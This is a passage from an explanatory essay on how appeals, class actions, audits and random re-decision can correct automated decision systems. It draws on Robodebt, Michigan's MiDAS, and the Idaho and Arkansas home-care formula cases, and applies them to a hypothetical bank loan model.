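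A more promising use is to have an AI system look for refusals that a person should re-examine, including ones that nobody appealed. If it misses a mistake, the applicant is no worse off, provided she can still appeal to a human. The human reviewer shouldn't see its verdict, though. An underwriter who learns that two systems have refused Aisha will probably take the second refusal as confirmation of the first, even if both systems made the same mistake.

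## Can individual challenges correct a faulty system?

If the underwriter approves Aisha's loan after all, the bank has corrected one decision, but it keeps using the model that refused her. Suppose the model underestimates people whose pay varies from month to month, and wrongly refuses 2,000 of them a year. If 5% appeal and every appeal succeeds, 100 people get their loans and 1,900 don't, and the model wrongly refuses another 2,000 the next year.

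Loan officers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a program repeats the same mistake in every case it applies to. In principle, this makes the program's mistake easier to fix, because the bank could learn from a single appeal what went wrong in all 2,000 cases. But two government systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, suggest that an appeal won't lead to a wider correction unless someone makes sure it does.

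### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The size of many benefits depended on the recipient's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients had to report. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a year. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

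Averaging income over the year works for someone on a steady salary. But suppose a student works full time for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then cuts back to A$200 a fortnight and claims a student benefit. She earns A$28,600 over 26 fortnights, an average of A$1,100. She correctly reported A$200 for each fortnight on the benefit, but the software uses the A$1,100 average instead and calculates a debt.

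Before Robodebt, staff asked employers or banks for the missing details. Under Robodebt, the student had to disprove the debt herself, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If she didn't, the government could add a 10% penalty and take the money from her tax refund. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), the agency went from raising around 20,000 potential debts a year to raising that many a week. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy approved a settlement for the people affected and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, of which it had collected about A$751 million.

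Only 1.1% of debts went through the internal review that the law provided for, and many reviewing officers simply averaged the income again. People could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided cases afresh. By March 2018, 450 people had appealed and 416 had received a decision, according to Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018). The tribunal had set aside 141 debts, varied 10 and left 265 unchanged.

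The people who won no longer had to pay, but the government kept using income averaging. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), the judge who led the tribunal when its replacement was before Parliament, cites totals from a later royal commission. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, held that averaged income could not establish a debt in law. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling. But the department didn't mention it to the tribunal in later cases, and kept averaging because some members still accepted the method.

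The department could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. If the department had appealed to the second level, the result would probably have become public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The government started about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), which suggests how much the lack of publicity mattered.

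The government also gave way to individuals who went to court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019 over a debt of A$3,725. Within a week the agency had cut the debt to A$603, and later it cut the debt to zero. The government then argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Her lawyers filed a second case for Deanna Amato, who had lost a tax refund of more than A$1,700 to a supposed debt of A$3,215. The agency checked her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

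In November 2019, two weeks before Amato's case was due to be heard, the government told staff to stop raising debts solely by averaging. It then conceded that her debt was invalid. By then it also faced a Senate inquiry and a class action. It later promised to refund what it had collected, and paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

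### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software decided many cases by itself and referred others to staff. One of its main errors was nearly the same as Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter seemed to have been working while claiming benefits. The agency treated this as fraud.

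Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had taken more than $14,000 from the pay of Jason Doss, a Ford worker, and that he still owed nearly $70,000, including a penalty of more than $62,000. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) notes that the agency's fund for penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

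Some people never had a real chance to respond. David Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency sent the notice to the wrong address, then ruled against him by default. The state eventually claimed more than $25,000 from him.

The agency later re-decided every fraud finding from this period that nobody had appealed, which organisations rarely do. The results are in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

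| | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by the computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a figure of 93%, which came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The 70% figure is the share of fraud findings that the agency couldn't support when it looked again, not the share of people who owed nothing. The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging if the employer didn't supply weekly figures.

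Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, an appeal rate of about 7%. Michigan also has a count of the wrong decisions that nobody appealed, which is missing for American health insurance. There were 43,928 of them, so even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the errors.

Appeals probably did not end the system. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015, the same year three accused men sued the state. The full review followed pressure from a member of Congress and state legislators. The agency settled a separate federal lawsuit in February 2017 and took another $196 from Doss's pay the next day.

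The three men's case became a class action for about 3,000 people who had lost wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), more than eight years after the men sued.

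### What carries over to machine learning

Neither system had learned its rules from data. Both used a method that anyone could explain in a sentence, and the Australian department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Opacity therefore didn't cause these failures, and explaining the method wouldn't have prevented them. They happened because accusing people had come to take very little work, few of the accused challenged the accusation, and the agency could lose to those who did and continue as before. The same could happen just as easily with a learned model.

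Finding the other victims would be harder, though. Once the Australian government had admitted that averaging was the problem, it could list the debts that depended on it. If a reviewer decides that the bank's model misjudged Aisha, there may be no single rule to search for. The bank could look for refused applicants who resemble her, but it would have to guess which resemblances matter. It can, however, rerun all its old applications through a corrected model much faster than an office full of people could reassess them.

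### Two challenges to home-care formulas

In Idaho and Arkansas, disabled people challenged a formula itself instead of disputing its results one at a time. Both states ran programmes under Medicaid, which pays for some disabled people's care at home.

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply, and the state refused to disclose the formula, saying it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which came to cover about 4,000 people. The plaintiffs first won because the state's letters told people their new budgets without adequately explaining why the amounts had dropped. A federal judge blocked the cuts, and an appeals court agreed in 2015.

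In 2016 the judge also ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process. To prove this, the challengers did need the formula, which they had obtained through the lawsuit, and experts to examine it. Some of the most damaging evidence was that the state had discarded most of its records as incomplete or unbelievable, then built the formula on the rest. An expert with access to an opaque model's training data could discover the same kind of problem.

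In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care people received. The formula cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. During the litigation, her side learned that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. But the state judge who struck the formula down in 2018 did so because the agency had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments.

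| Ruling | Winning argument | What challengers had to know about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2015 | The letters didn't explain the cuts | Nothing |
| Idaho, 2016 | The formula gave arbitrary results | The formula, its data and how well it worked |
| Arkansas, 2018 | The state skipped public consultation | That the state was using it |
| Amato, 2019 | Averaged income doesn't prove a debt | That the software averaged income |

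Three of these four arguments didn't require a detailed explanation of the calculation. The easier arguments also achieved less. Idaho could have satisfied the first ruling by writing better letters. Arkansas could consult the public and try again, and it introduced a different assessment system in 2019. Only the second Idaho ruling and Amato's case established that the method itself was unacceptable.

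Collective cases have other advantages. The operator can't end one by paying one person, and a group can afford an expert. Stewart points out that software also leaves a pattern across thousands of decisions, which a group can use as evidence even if no single decision looks suspicious. But these cases are slow and depend on lawyers who will risk not being paid. Murphy thought nobody could have brought the Robodebt class action unless the law firm had worked on a no-win, no-fee basis.

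Collective remedies can also miss people who don't come forward. Eligible people had to register by May 2026 to be considered for a payment from the A$475 million. The government had sent them notices, but people who ignored the original debt letter might ignore these too.

### How an operator could learn from appeals

An operator that wanted to find its own errors could start by recording why reviewers reverse each decision. Michigan did this for part of its review, as reported in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Among 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled:

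- 72% involved averaged wages;
- 15% followed new information from the claimant;
- 7.5% involved information that had arrived after the decision and was sitting in the file;
- 5% involved people who had not been overpaid at all;
- 0.5% were cases that the state's hearing system had sent back.

The first reason suggests fixing the system by writing a new rule, the second by contacting people before accusing them, and the third by checking the post. If the agency had kept such a list for its appeals in 2014, it might have noticed the averaging problem within months.

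The operator needs to decide in advance how many reversals will make it stop. For a legal error, the number should be one. If a tribunal rules that a method can't prove a debt, its reasoning applies to everyone whose debt was calculated that way, so the agency should either follow the ruling or ask a court to overrule it. Murphy criticised the government for doing neither, when it had already received about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017.

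For factual errors, the bank should count reversals, because a single one may be a fluke. Aisha's bank might decide that if reviewers reverse 20 refusals for the same reason in a month, the model may still approve similar applicants but not refuse them until somebody has investigated. The count should include cases that the bank settles or quietly changes before a hearing, since otherwise it could avoid the limit by giving in early, as the Australian government did with Masterton. The limit shouldn't be a percentage of all refusals, because if hardly anyone appeals, that percentage will stay tiny however bad the model is.

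When the bank finds a shared cause, it should reopen the other affected cases without waiting for people to ask, so that a single appeal could also help the 1,900 people who didn't appeal.

Australia has since tried to make agencies learn from appeals. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. The president can also refer an important case to a senior panel, and most other members must consider that panel's decisions. Kyrou was confident that these and other changes would have exposed Robodebt by 2017, but admitted that a department could still avoid a panel decision by settling the case.

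Early signs are mixed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that most had no agency-wide way to use tribunal results to improve their decisions. The agencies learned least from cases that settled. According to the report's postscript, the Department of Social Services announced in October 2024 that it would recalculate certain debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal decision in August had cast doubt on that method. The revived Administrative Review Council began an inquiry into social security reviews in May 2025.

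### Why overturn rates mislead

In 2018, critics and defenders of Robodebt both cited the tribunal's results. In SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal*, Senator Rachel Siewert said that if a third of appealed debts were wrong, people should worry about the rest. A department spokeswoman replied that the debts set aside made up less than 0.1% of reviews that had ended in a debt.

As with the British benefit figures, neither number measures how often the system was wrong, because neither shows how many unappealed debts were wrong. The tribunal's results aren't a sure guide even to the debts it examined. Some of the debts it upheld were probably genuine, because people had sent in payslips that confirmed them, but it upheld others because a tribunal member accepted averaging. The government eventually conceded that every debt based solely on averaging was invalid.

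Shavell's model predicts that appealed decisions will be wrong more often than the others, but Michigan's experience shows the danger of relying on this. In the year to September 2016, judges changed 41% of the unemployment agency's decisions they reviewed. These were decisions of all kinds, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% of unappealed fraud findings that the agency reversed. Still, 41% would have been far too low as an upper limit on the error rate in the fraud cases, perhaps because people who never received a notice couldn't appeal.

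### Re-deciding a random sample

Suppose Aisha's bank has 20,000 unappealed refusals and wants to know how many were wrong. It draws 400 at random, and independent underwriters who can't see the model's scores decide them again and reverse 60, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.15 ± 0.035,

or about 11.5% to 18.5%. The bank can therefore estimate that between 2,300 and 3,700 of the 20,000 refusals would not survive a fresh look. If it had reversed 600 other refusals on appeal, appeals were correcting only about one error in six.

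The underwriters make mistakes too. If they reverse 80% of wrong refusals but also 5% of right ones, then a 15% reversal rate means that 0.80e + 0.05(1 − e) = 0.15, where e is the true error rate, so e is about 13.3%. A larger problem is that when someone never appealed, their file contains only what the bank already knew. The reviewers should contact the people in the sample, as Michigan's agency did in some of its cases, or they will miss errors that only the applicant could reveal.

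The 60 people get their loans, and the reasons for the 60 reversals can guide a search for other wrongful refusals. If 40 of them had irregular pay, the bank should reopen every refusal of someone with irregular pay. If the reasons are all different, the bank knows that thousands of people were wrongly refused but not which ones. It must then either re-decide all 20,000 cases or write to everyone and offer an easy way to ask for a review. At an hour per case, one underwriter would need about ten weeks to review the sample and about ten years to review every case.

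The US Social Security Administration already does something like this for disability benefits. It samples both approvals and refusals by the state offices that handle claims like Ruth's. But the law also requires it to check at least half of those offices' approvals before paying, and has no matching rule for refusals. The government saves money by checking approvals but usually loses money by checking refusals.

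The best-known study of random checks, published by Daniel Ho and colleagues in 2019, had discouraging results. It examined the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from American veterans over benefits. For more than a decade, the board sent about 5% of its draft decisions, chosen at random, to a team of lawyers who looked for errors before the board issued them. Compared with unchecked decisions, the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the next court or how often that court found fault with the decision.

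The researchers traced this to the programme's purpose. The board used the checks to calculate an official accuracy rate, which it wanted to keep high, so the team had reason to flag only glaring errors. The board reported accuracy above 90% while the court was sending back most of the cases it heard. These lawyers were checking drafts, not deciding cases afresh, so the result doesn't show that re-deciding would fail. But it suggests that an organisation shouldn't control a measure that others will use to judge it. A regulator or tribunal should draw the bank's sample and choose the reviewers.

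### Whether individual rights are a distraction

Some critics think the focus on individual challenges is misplaced. Stewart cites the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argues that remedies for individuals can't address structural harms. On this view, the people a system has harmed are left to expose it, while the government avoids asking whether it should use the system at all. They would have the government audit such systems before using them and ban the ones that fail.

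Robodebt gives this objection some support. In 2018, the department's spokeswoman defended the scheme by saying that people had had ample opportunity to explain their circumstances, which turned the right to object into an argument for continuing it. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a statement by the American digital rights group EFF, treats due process as only a beginning. It holds that governments should use only interpretable, explainable and auditable systems for consequential decisions, which would rule out many popular kinds of AI.

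But outside investigators can also miss problems that emerge in individual cases. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017. According to the same spokeswoman, the ombudsman found that asking people to explain discrepancies was "entirely reasonable and appropriate", and that the debts were consistent with earlier manual investigations. Carney had identified the legal flaw that March while deciding one person's case.

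Complaints are also better than random samples at finding rare errors. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 people, and a fault affects 100 of them, say everyone whose surname contains an apostrophe. A random sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including at least one of these people, since 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33. If each of the 100 has a 5% chance of appealing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The reviewer still has to recognise the cause.

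Audits are better than individual challenges at finding common errors that people can't see, such as a slight bias against one group. No single applicant would have grounds to complain, but an auditor with a large enough sample could find the pattern. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also wanted agencies to make their algorithms available to independent experts.

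The objection is strongest on money, because the two approaches compete for it. An agency that can afford only one can reasonably use the appeal rate to choose. Where most people with good cases already appeal, better hearings will help them most. Where 7% appeal, as in Michigan, the agency should first spend the money on re-deciding a random sample of cases, and stop using the system if too many of its decisions were wrong.
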